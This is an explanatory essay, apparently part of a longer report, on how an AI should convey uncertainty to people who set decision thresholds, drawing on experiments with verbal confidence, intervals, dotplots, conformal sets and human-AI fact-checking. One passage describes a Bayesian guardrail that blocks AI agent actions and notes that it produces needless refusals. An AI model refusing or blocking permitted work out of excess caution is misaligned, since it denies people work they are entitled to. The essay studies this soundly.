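A model may not use a confidence word the way people do, even if it interprets the word correctly. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions and express their confidence in words. They then fitted a value to each word to estimate how often answers using it were right. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's "almost certain" got a value of 68%, compared with 92% in studies of people, and its "very likely" got 36%, compared with 85%. Its "I think" got 71%, so a user who trusted "very likely" more than "I think" would have been misled.

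The exact values are unreliable. "Likely" was assigned 0%, probably because there were too few examples, and GPT-4o is an old model. The method is still useful because it treats a word as a group of forecasts whose results anyone can count. If an AI called 100 old versions "unlikely" to leak and 12 turned out to leak, the company can read the word as 12%, just as it could correct an inaccurate forecast of 5%.

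Words can stand in for probabilities only if the AI keeps using them in the same way. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions while casting them in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. In the neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in either words or numbers, or not at all. In strict hierarchies they almost always expressed it, often in both words and numbers. The accuracy of their stated confidence also changed drastically with the role. A company would have to check how the AI uses these words under the instructions the company will actually give it.

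### The case for words

People usually find it more natural to express uncertainty in words. Many also worry that a number like 15% makes an AI's rough guess look like a measurement. Ulmer and colleagues argue that this is a particular danger with machines, whose figures may seem more authoritative than they are, and that a vague word can usefully show that the estimate is vague.

A practitioner defends the use of words in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, writing that analysts rarely consult the Directive 203 scale, that much of their best work happens in quick emails and phone calls, and that a customer often needs to know only that something is likely. The word is enough when the decision would be the same anywhere in the range it covers. A panel that would delay at any risk above 10% doesn't need to know whether a "likely" leak has a 60% or an 80% chance.

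False precision is a weaker reason to avoid numbers than it seems, because an AI that isn't sure can report a range such as "between 5% and 25%", which the panel can compare with its threshold. Reporting the strength of the evidence is a separate problem that vaguer wording doesn't solve, since the panel can't tell from "unlikely" whether the AI ran ten thousand tests or none.

Putting probabilities into words also loses distinctions that forecasters can make. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters of political events can usefully distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability, while people asked to list probability words tend to produce only five or six. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for "unlikely" without first deciding what number it stands for.

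The preference for expressing probabilities in words is mostly the speaker's. Ulmer and colleagues report that listeners tend to prefer numbers, and that doctors and intelligence analysts often prefer to give numbers when the consequences are serious. When an AI reports a finding, the listener is the person who sets the values, so the AI's convenience or its habit of imitating human prose is a weak reason to give that person only a word.

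### Giving the word and the number together

Intelligence analysts have long tried to make their words precise. *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay on the CIA's website about writing official estimates, describes the task as finding language that would "convey to the reader our exact judgment". From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit tested adding a number to the word, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". According to an account cited by Wintle and colleagues, the analysts resisted at first because numbers might look scientific, but they got used to them, and the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgements.

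The experiments support giving both words and numbers, but they tested the standard range for each word, which isn't precise enough for the release panel. If the AI writes "very unlikely (5–20%)", everyone may understand it and still not know whether to release the version, because the panel's 10% threshold lies inside the range. Budescu recommends letting authors give a narrower range when the evidence allows it, such as "likely (65–75%)". For the panel, the AI could write "very unlikely (12–18%)" or "very unlikely (about 15%)".

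In an experiment that Wintle and colleagues cite, people's estimates stayed closer to the intended meaning when the text gave both ends of the range, as in "0–33%", than when it gave only "less than 33%". An AI that means 0–10% should therefore write both numbers.

These studies measured how well people understood the reports, not what they decided afterwards. A word beside a number could still lead readers to the wrong decision. The panel should delay at a 15% risk because its threshold is 10%, but "very unlikely" sounds like a reason to release. The AI could leave out the word and write "a 15% chance that this version exposes customer records". The panel can compare that directly with its threshold, though losing the familiar phrase may matter to readers who are uncomfortable with numbers.

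## When is a single probability not enough?

A single probability from the AI is enough when the panel must choose now between releasing and delaying, and the losses of 9 and 1 are fixed. The expected loss from either choice changes in a straight line with the risk, so if the AI isn't sure what the risk is, the panel can use the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely each one is.

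Suppose the AI gives each of two versions a 10% risk of being faulty. For the first, 10% is a settled rate. Thousands of similar versions have been released, one in ten was faulty, and no available test can tell which ones are faulty. The second version contains either a patched or an unpatched copy of a component, and the AI can't see which. The two are equally likely, and the risk is 1% if the copy is patched and 19% if it isn't.

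The expected loss from releasing the first version is 0.90. For the second it is the average of 0.09 and 1.71, which is also 0.90. Delaying either version also has an expected loss of 0.90, because 10% is exactly the panel's threshold. A panel that has to decide immediately has no reason to treat the two versions differently.

### When someone could find out more

Suppose an engineer can find out in an hour which copy the second version contains. If it is the patched one, the panel releases the version, with an expected loss of 0.09. If not, the panel delays, with an expected loss of 0.81. The average expected loss is 0.45, half what it would be without the check. The same check on the first version would leave its risk at 10% and the expected loss at 0.90.

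Economists call this saving the value of information. It is the expected loss if the panel makes the best choice now, minus the expected loss if it chooses after seeing the result. The value is zero for the first version and 0.45 for the second, so in the second the panel should order the check if it counts an hour's work as a loss of less than 0.45.

A check is worth something only if its result could change the decision. If the two possible risks were 12% and 28%, the panel would delay the version whatever the engineer found. An imperfect check can still be useful. Suppose the engineer identifies the copy correctly 80% of the time. The risk is then 4.6% after a finding of "patched" and 15.4% after "unpatched". The panel releases the version after "patched" and delays it after "unpatched", for an average loss of 0.63, so the check is worth 0.27.

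A report of "10%" leaves out how much a short check would change the estimate. The panel needs something like "10%, but an hour's check would move this to 1% or 19%".

### Outcomes that come in amounts

A single probability is also not enough when the harm depends on the size of an event. Suppose the panel scores the harm from a leak of 10,000 records as 9, and believes that harm grows with the square of the leak's size, so that twice as many records means four times the harm. The AI estimates that two versions each have an 8% chance of leaking, and that a leak from either would expose 10,000 records on average. A leak from the first version would always expose about 10,000 records, while a leak from the second would be equally likely to expose 2,000 or 18,000.

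For the first version, releasing has an expected loss of 0.72, compared with 0.92 for delaying, so the panel should release it. For the second, a small leak has a loss of 0.36 and a large one has a loss of 29.16, for an average of 14.76. Releasing it has an expected loss of 1.18, so the panel should delay. If the harm were proportional to the number of records, knowing the average leak size would have been enough.

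The AI could do this sum itself if it knew how the harm grows with size. But that is for the panel to judge, and another panel may judge differently. If the AI reports the whole distribution, each panel can apply its own scale of harm.

A single probability can also be too little information when it applies to many decisions. A company that releases a hundred versions, each with a well-established 10% risk of a fault, should expect about ten faulty ones. If the 10% instead comes from doubt about a component that all the versions share, the company will have either about one faulty version or about nineteen. A company that could survive ten faulty versions but not nineteen needs to know where the 10% comes from.

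A single probability may not be enough when someone has to choose an amount. For example, a hospital must decide how many nurses to schedule for a shift, and it considers each missing nurse nine times as bad as each idle one. An AI forecasts how many nurses the shift will need.

| Nurses needed | Chance | One dot for each 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | ●●●● |
| 6 | 40% | ●●●●●●●● |
| 7 | 25% | ●●●●● |
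| 8 | 10% | ●● |
| 9 | 5% | ● |

Adding another nurse is worthwhile if the shift has more than a 10% chance of needing that nurse, by the same arithmetic as the release threshold. The chance is 15% for an eighth nurse and 5% for a ninth, so the hospital should schedule eight. The most likely number needed is six and the average is 6.4, but scheduling six would have an expected loss of 5.6, compared with 2.1 for eight.

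### Intervals, dots and sets

The most common way to summarize a distribution is with an interval, such as a range that has a 95% chance of containing the outcome. For this shift, it would run from five to eight nurses. An interval is easy to write, but the hospital can't tell from it whether eight nurses is likely or very unlikely. A ward with different costs would need a different cut-off, which it can't work out from the two ends of the interval.

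People also misread intervals. *MetaExplorer* (2023), which presents a tool for combining study results, cites earlier research showing that this is widespread. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that even researchers often misinterpret intervals.

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested intervals on people who would use them at work. They showed 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants, 30-day forecasts of how much care patients would need and how many colleagues would be absent. Each forecast was a dark line inside a lighter band marking the 95% interval.

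The staff could easily tell on which days they needed to change the schedule, scoring at least 0.94 on that question, where 1 is perfect. But they scored only 0.38 when asked on which days the forecast of care was least uncertain, and 0.31 when asked on which days the forecast of absences was most uncertain. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its widest or narrowest, even though a note explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

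The bands also made them less confident in their decisions. Average confidence was 5.00 out of 7 with the line alone and 3.94 with the band, although they answered the other questions about equally well. One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another suggested scheduling spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend building such advice into the display. Their study was small, used partly invented data and tested no other way of showing uncertainty. They also point out that people in some earlier studies understood intervals without any explanation.

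The dots in the table above form a simple quantile dotplot, a chart in which each dot stands for an equal share of the probability. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) used 20 dots per plot, each worth 5%. With dots of that size, a planner who accepts at most a 10% chance of being short of nurses can leave up to two dots uncovered. Seven nurses leave three dots uncovered and eight leave one, so the planner schedules eight without calculating anything.

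According to *MetaExplorer*, several experiments have found that people draw better conclusions from these charts than from intervals. In a 2018 experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people used one of twelve displays of a bus's arrival time to decide when to leave for the stop, and were paid according to the result. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) points out that a perfectly rational reader could have recovered the full distribution from any of the graphical displays, and even from the average alone, so differences in results between those displays came from how people read them. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) cites the bus experiment as evidence that dotplots work, but also found that people need to learn to read them. In its first pilot, participants who had never seen a dotplot thought it looked fuzzier than a smooth curve. After an explanation, a second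 group rated the dotplot more concrete than the curve.

A chart with 20 dots can't show a chance smaller than 5%. The hospital that delays software at a 1% risk would need at least a hundred dots, and preferably several hundred.

When the outcome is a category, an AI can report a prediction set, which is a list of answers that probably includes the right one. Conformal prediction builds such sets with a guarantee on how often they include the right answer. Suppose a radiology AI has assessed 99 past scans with known diagnoses, and in 95 of them it gave the correct diagnosis a probability of at least 8%. For a new scan, the AI lists every diagnosis to which it gives at least 8%. If the new scan is like the old ones, it is equally likely to take any place when all 100 are ranked by the probability the AI gave the correct diagnosis, so there is a 95% chance that its correct diagnosis is on the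 list.

The guarantee doesn't require the AI's probabilities to be accurate. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes it as holding for any distribution of cases and for limited data. A poor AI produces longer lists. But the 95% is an average, so an AI could include the right answer in nearly all the easy cases and in far fewer of the hard ones. To limit this problem, *Decision-Centric Research* (2026), which tests an AI that advises on scientific work, calibrated its lists separately for each of ten types of decision. It drew the calibration and test cases from different fields, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply, and the paper had to measure how often the lists contained the right answer.

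A set of possible outcomes leaves out their probabilities. In the liver example, a mass with a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant would be reported as "benign or malignant", and so would a mass with those chances reversed. If the chance of cancer were 5%, the set would contain only "benign", though a physician might still want a biopsy. For the release panel, a 15% risk and a 45% risk would both be reported as "faulty or sound".

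Sets are more useful when there are many possible answers and the person can narrow them down. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration* cites an experiment in which people were more accurate with sets than with a single suggested answer. It also cites an algorithm that tailors sets to the people using them, which improved their accuracy more than standard conformal sets did.

### How good the evidence is

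A probability distribution describes a finding but not the quality of the evidence for it. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes direct uncertainty, which is about the fact or number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the underlying evidence. People usually express direct uncertainty as a probability or range, and indirect uncertainty as a list of caveats or a rating.

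A coin that someone has tossed and covered illustrates the different things one can be unsure of. The chance that it shows heads is one half. That number is itself somewhat uncertain, because a coin that starts heads up lands that way about 51% of the time. And if the coin came from a trickster, it might have two heads, in which case the whole calculation is wrong. It is hard to put a number on that last doubt. An AI reviewing software is in a similar position if it reports a probability of 15% that depends on test results another team supplied and it couldn't check.

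Like intelligence analysts, medical reviewers and the IPCC rate the evidence separately from the likelihood. Medical reviewers use GRADE, which sorts evidence into four levels, from high to very low certainty. The IPCC bases its confidence in a finding on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree.

Leaving out the second rating can have serious consequences. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that helped make the case for war. After the invasion, inspectors found no active weapons of mass destruction. The Butler Review, an official inquiry, found no deliberate distortion, but concluded that the dossier hadn't been clear enough about the intelligence assessors' warnings on the limits of their evidence.

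It is less obvious how a value-setter should respond when an AI gives a probability of 15% but rates the evidence as weak. If the AI is calibrated, the 15% already accounts for that weakness. The value-setter then has reason to look for better evidence or check the AI's record on similar cases, but not to treat the 15% as 10% or 20%.

People adjust how they use a probability when they also see a confidence rating. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), participants saw a forecast risk and the forecaster's confidence rating, then decided whether to turn off a circuit. When the forecaster's confidence was low rather than high, they were generally more likely to turn it off at a 25% risk and less likely to at 50% and 75%. The low rating made their decisions depend less on the forecast. That is sensible if the forecast didn't already account for the forecaster's doubts, but if it did, participants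 counted those doubts twice. An AI that gives a confidence rating with a probability should therefore state whether the probability already accounts for its doubts.

*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* reports randomised trials in Norway and the United States about wearing glasses to protect against COVID-19. People who read about the margin of error, or about how uncertain the evidence was overall, were less likely to say they would wear glasses during a surge. That makes sense if they took the caveat to mean that the benefit was probably smaller. But if the estimate already allowed for the weak evidence, the caveat alone was a poor reason to give up a cheap precaution. *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, which reports another pair of trials from the pandemic, notes that researchers know little about how people react to ratings of evidence quality.

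### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experts often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people. In the first, people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in the United Kingdom, 1,484,000. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

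| What people read | Trust in the number (out of 7) | Trust in the report's writers (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and vague statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The vague statement clearly reduced trust, but the small drop with the range could have been chance. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a vague statement lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. The results were similar for migration figures, which are politically contested, and people's attitudes to migration did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty. In the fifth experiment, readers of a live BBC News article noticed the range around the unemployment rate, but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other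 readers did.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of 7 and had no significant effect on trust in its source. A vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in its source by 0.12. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the United Kingdom, a range had no significant effect on trust, even when the figure was a forecast of deaths in the coming week.

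People's reactions vary more than these averages show. The 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues describes earlier studies in which between 25% and 49% of people took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In one set of small focus groups, a confidence interval around the benefit of breast screening confused less educated women and made them trust the information less, while more educated women wanted patients to see the interval.

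The loss of trust is small, so an AI has little excuse for leaving out a range. Some loss is even appropriate, since people should rely less on a number with a wide range than on an exact one. A more worrying result for the panel is that when the 2020 experimenters halved or doubled the width of the range, people didn't see the number as significantly more or less certain. A panel might therefore react the same way to "between 10% and 20%" and "between 5% and 25%".

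Most of this research concerns official statistics, and people may react differently to an AI. The nurse-scheduling study is one of the few direct tests. Adding uncertainty bands didn't significantly change how much the staff trusted the system, but with 16 participants the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### When plausible models disagree

An AI may be unsure because several explanations fit the evidence and imply very different risks. For example, it might have four theories about a software version.

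| Theory | How plausible it is | Risk if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The new code is sound | 60% | 2% |
| One module has a minor flaw | 30% | 8% |
| Two modules interact badly | 9% | 30% |
| The login system is broken | 1% | 90% |

The average risk, weighted by plausibility, is 7.2%, so the panel would release the version. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a more cautious figure for deciding whether to block an AI agent's actions. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. Someone who wants to be sure of not underestimating the danger should use the highest risk that any member predicts. But Bengio and colleagues leave out theories that are too implausible.

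Their rule ranks the theories from most to least plausible. It keeps a theory if its plausibility is at least a fraction α of the combined plausibility of that theory and all those ranked above it. The cautious estimate is the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. For the four theories in the table, the fractions are 100%, 33%, 9% and 1%. With α at 20%, only the top two theories remain and the estimate is 8%. With α at 5%, the third also remains and the estimate is 30%. With α at 0.5%, all four remain and the estimate is 90%.

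If α is less than δ times the plausibility that the true theory had before any evidence came in, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate will never fall below the risk according to the true theory, however long the AI keeps using it. This guarantee assumes that the true theory is on the list and that the AI has calculated the plausibilities correctly. It also requires a very small α when there are many theories. With 1,024 theories that start out equally plausible, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.005%, so the rule keeps theories that the evidence has made very unlikely.

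Bengio and colleagues tried the rule on a simulated ten-lever slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high. A guardrail blocked any lever whose estimated chance of causing an explosion exceeded a set limit. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every lever, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked few levers and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

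The guarantee leads to needless refusals. With α at 5%, the release panel would receive an estimate of 30% and delay the version. If the average of 7.2% is right, the expected loss is 0.93 for delaying and 0.65 for releasing. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. The panel also needs to know that the 30% is an upper limit, or it will count the harm of a leak twice.

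### Is it reasonable to dislike a vague probability?

Many people would accept a risk known to be 10% but avoid one that is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, even if they had no way of checking either. Psychologists call this ambiguity aversion. Kerr and colleagues suggest that it may explain why a vague statement reduces trust more than a range does.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the classic case in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. You name a colour, draw a ball, and win a prize if it matches. Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour they name. No estimate of the second urn's contents can justify this, because red and black would each need to have less than a 50% chance, and the two chances must add up to 100%.

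Critics of ambiguity aversion think this is a mistake. If you choose your colour by tossing a fair coin, the second urn gives you exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever it contains, so they think paying extra for the first urn is a waste. They would make the same point about the two versions with a 10% risk, since a panel that can't investigate should expect a loss of 0.90 from either.

Defenders reply that the average is often arbitrary. The evidence may not show that the patched and unpatched copies are equally likely, and an equally careful AI might put the chance of the patched copy at 30%. The average risk would then be 13.6%, and the panel would delay. Refusing to settle on one number when the evidence doesn't support one isn't an arithmetic error. One alternative is to judge each action by its worst expected loss across the plausible range.

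Suppose the AI's best estimate is 8% and its plausible range is 1% to 15%. At 8%, the expected loss is 0.72 for releasing and 0.92 for delaying. The worst-case rule evaluates releasing at 15%, which gives a loss of 1.35, and delaying at 1%, which gives 0.99. The panel therefore delays, and if 8% was the right average, its expected loss is 0.20 higher than if it had released. The rule is also partly arbitrary, because someone has to decide where the plausible range ends. If it ended at 10%, the panel would release.

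Much of the dislike of vague probabilities comes from ordinary concerns that a panel can address directly. If it suspects that it could learn more by waiting, it can order a test. If it fears that a shared fault could cause many leaks at once, it can count a mass leak as worse. If it distrusts whoever supplied the estimate, it can check the AI's record. When none of these concerns applies and the AI has a good record on similar software, the panel does better on average by using the 8% estimate. The worst-case rule is easier to defend for a new kind of software, where there is no record to show that 8% is a better estimate than 12%. A panel that wants to apply that rule also needs the AI to report the 1% and the 15%.

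## Do people decide better when they see the AI's confidence?

A panel member who reads "15%" can treat it as advice, look at the code changes herself and form her own view of the risk. Or she can accept the 15% and compare it with her threshold. Reassessing the risk has the same right answer for every panel, but the right decision depends on the panel's threshold, so panels with thresholds of 10% and 25% should decide differently on the same 15%.

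Most experiments on AI confidence test how well people judge facts with an AI's help. Researchers ask questions with known answers and count the correct responses, so all mistakes count equally. That would be a poor way to score the release panel. Given its weights, the first panel is right to delay 100 versions that each have a 15% risk of a fault, but it would score about 15 out of 100 if each delay counted as a prediction of a fault. A panel with the same weights that wrongly released them all would score about 85.

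The proposed division of labour depends on people weighing probabilities well. The evidence on that comes mostly from weather forecasts and criminal courts.

### Salting roads on a forecast

A manager deciding whether to salt the roads before a cold night has much the same problem as the release panel. Salting costs the same whether or not the roads freeze, so the threshold probability of freezing is the cost of salting divided by the cost of ice on an untreated road. If salting costs 1,000 and ice costs 10,000, the threshold is 10%.

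Public forecasts usually give a single temperature, so the manager can't tell whether the chance of freezing is above or below 10%. Suppose the forecast low is 2 °C and forecast errors follow a bell curve. The chance of freezing is about 2% if the standard deviation of the errors is one degree, and about 16% if it is two degrees.

In 2006, Roulston and colleagues tested whether people make good use of the probability. LeClerc (2014) describes the experiment in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. Participants with no advanced training in statistics or weather science played the manager of a road maintenance company. Those who saw the chance of freezing beside the temperature made better decisions than those who saw the temperature alone. Participants also did better when they saw only how likely the temperature was to fall within the forecast's usual margin of error.

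Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, ran further road-salting experiments and again found that uncertainty estimates led to better decisions. Large forecast errors made participants trust the forecasts less and salt less often, but the uncertainty estimates weakened this effect. Similarly, a panel told of a 5% risk may be less likely to drop a good AI after its first leak, because the panel knew that a leak was possible.

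Some officials would rather have a recommendation. LeClerc quotes a US Army Corps of Engineers general who told atmospheric scientists in 2013, "We need less data and more decision-level information." But a recommendation assumes the same threshold for everybody, and advice to salt tonight may be right for a motorway but wasteful for a farm track. LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, point out that probabilities could help users who tolerate different amounts of risk.

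These results are encouraging for the hand-over, but they show only that ordinary people can apply weights that someone else gives them. The game set the costs, so participants didn't have to decide how bad an icy road is. It's also unclear whether everyone gains equally. Grounds (2016) took up that question in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* because earlier studies had left it open.

### Judges who departed from the risk score

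Judges, unlike the players, use their own weights. In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began giving judges a score at sentencing that estimated how likely a person convicted of a nonviolent felony was to commit another crime. A low score came with a recommendation to keep the person out of jail or prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied how judges responded to the scores.

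The scores had some influence. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants on either side of the cut-off, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those who just qualified for leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to be in jail or prison afterwards, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges kept fewer than half of the people recommended for leniency out of custody. The overall incarceration rate didn't change, there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

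Judges departed from the scores most systematically for young defendants. Youth is one of the best predictors of crime, so young people tend to get high scores. After the courts adopted the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points and their sentences grew by 12%, relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimated by simulation that these increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53% if judges had followed every recommendation.

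It isn't obvious whether the judges made a mistake. Suppose a judge gives a weight of 3 to freeing someone who reoffends and 2 to locking up someone who wouldn't have. Her threshold for prison is 2/(2 + 3) = 40%. If she thinks prison does more harm to a 19-year-old and raises the 2 to 4.5, her threshold becomes 60%. If an older defendant and the 19-year-old each have a 50% risk of reoffending, she would imprison the older one and release the younger one. A judge who uses 40% for everybody, but wrongly believes that the 19-year-old's risk is 35%, would make the same two decisions. We can't tell from their sentences alone which judge is misreading the facts.

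Stevenson and Doleac think values explain much of the leniency. American courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because people consider the young less to blame for their actions. In the journal version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) call the departures "suggestive of alternative objectives". If they are right, researchers who count every departure as a prediction error have exaggerated how much algorithms could improve on judges. In one earlier simulation, an algorithm cut crime by up to 24% without adding to the jail population.

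But not every departure is a value judgement worth respecting. In the courts where the scores had the most influence, judges were more lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with Black defendants who had the same scores, which few judges would endorse as a principle. Judges also told Stevenson and Doleac that they suffer more if someone they release commits a crime than if they lock up someone harmless. Their decisions may therefore reflect the risk to their own careers as well as to the public.

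The form of a risk score can make it harder to separate how dangerous a defendant is from whether she deserves leniency. Sawyer (2018), in *Breaking open the "black box"*, imagines a judge sentencing a 19-year-old woman for stealing a car with friends. The judge could see her age as a reason for leniency or as a sign of danger. Then he learns that she is "high risk", but he knows little about how the scoring works. If he wants to be lenient because of her age, he should know that her age also contributed to the label. Otherwise he might treat the label as a separate fact that outweighs her youth.

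### Checking facts with an AI's help

The most informative experiment on people judging facts comes from Google DeepMind, an AI company. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini models had written in answer to users. Careful human raters had already determined which sentences were accurate.

The AI that checked the sentences broke each one into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining attempts that agreed with that verdict. This measure was fairly well calibrated.

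The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. The human raters, 475 people recruited online without any test of their fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of several raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the raters' verdict otherwise.

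| Who gave the verdicts | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 sentences with low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, by majority | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people on the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people who saw its evidence on the 280 | 91.3% | 84.5% |

Sending 280 sentences to people produced a net gain of about 30 correct verdicts. This gain may be slightly overestimated, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure it.

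The researchers then tried to improve people's verdicts by showing them parts of the AI's work. Ten groups of about 72 people rated 280 low-confidence sentences. One group had no help, and the others saw different combinations of search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, including one group that saw two opposing arguments from the AI. Individual raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw only the search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3% of the time, and no other kind of help produced a statistically significant gain.

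We can see why by separating the sentences the AI judged correctly from those it got wrong. When its verdict was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence got 84% correct, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When its verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help. They over-relied on the AI, which led them away from answers they would have got right themselves. People who saw only the verdict and its confidence also over-relied on the AI, despite warnings that the verdict could be wrong. Showing only the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong.

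The final figure of 91.3% partly reflects practice as well as evidence. Many of the people in that round had rated sentences before, and the comparison figure of 89.3% came from an earlier round. By a later round, unaided individual raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and the combined system reached 90.3% without showing anyone the AI's evidence. By then the evidence gave no measurable benefit. Showing people the AI's full work, with its verdicts and confidence, cut the odds of a correct answer by about a quarter.

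### Why confidence sorted cases well but misled the reader

When Jain and colleagues used the AI's confidence to divide the work between the AI and people, they knew how often each was right at each confidence level. The raters didn't have this information. A rater who saw "low (60%)" beside a verdict would have needed to know her own accuracy on that kind of sentence to decide whether to trust the AI or herself.

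Suppose she is right on 70% of the difficult sentences and the AI on 60%, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the odds that she is right are (0.7 × 0.4) to (0.3 × 0.6), or 28 to 18, so she should keep her answer. When they agree, she has nothing to change. The AI's verdict can make her more or less sure, but it should never change her answer. But if she could tell that she was nearly guessing on a sentence, with a 55% chance of being right, the odds would be 22 to 27 and she should switch. So the verdict and its confidence help her only if she can tell when she is nearly guessing.

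Dividing the work also removed most of the information from the confidence figure. The researchers gave the raters only sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower, and the comparison covered the 280 sentences at 62% or lower. The figures the raters saw there were therefore all low and fairly similar, so they did little to help a rater tell the AI's good verdicts from its bad ones.

People make the combined system more accurate only because their mistakes differ from the AI's. If the raters had copied the AI's verdict on all 280 sentences, accuracy would have fallen back to 87.7%, and the company would have paid for hundreds of hours of human work with no benefit.

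In the release example, this suggests that the company could use the AI's confidence to choose which versions a human code reviewer should check, and show that reviewer the AI's test results but not its verdict. The panel does need to see the probability, because its job is to compare it with the threshold.

### Missing, inaccurate and ambiguous confidence

AI systems often give no confidence figure, so readers infer one from the writing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read answers and explanations from three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The readers overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A panel could therefore find a two-page account of why a version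 is safe more reassuring than a single sentence based on the same tests.

Steyvers and colleagues then changed the explanations to open with uncertain or confident language, depending on the model's internal probability for its answer. Readers' estimates became more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The researchers had picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and two of the models were right only 50% and 55% of the time. People may overestimate an AI less on the easier questions they usually ask.

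Expressing doubt helps only if the AI doubts its wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out, sometimes wrongly, and asked 210 people to judge the AI's moves. People who saw only the AI's usual message accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell them from the right ones. When the AI described its piece precisely and expressed doubt on moves that the researchers knew were wrong, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones.

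No real AI can identify exactly which of its moves are wrong. When the AI's expressions of doubt came from the model's own uncertainty rather than from its actual errors, people deferred to them without deciding any better. That uncertainty was higher for a wrong move than for a right one only about 55% of the time, where chance is 50%, so people had little to gain from following it.

A confidence score with a modest error can also do harm, and most people don't notice the error. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people which of three cities a photo showed. Each person answered first, then saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score and could change the answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

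| Average stated confidence | True accuracy | Gain in people's accuracy after seeing the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 70% | 11.9 points |
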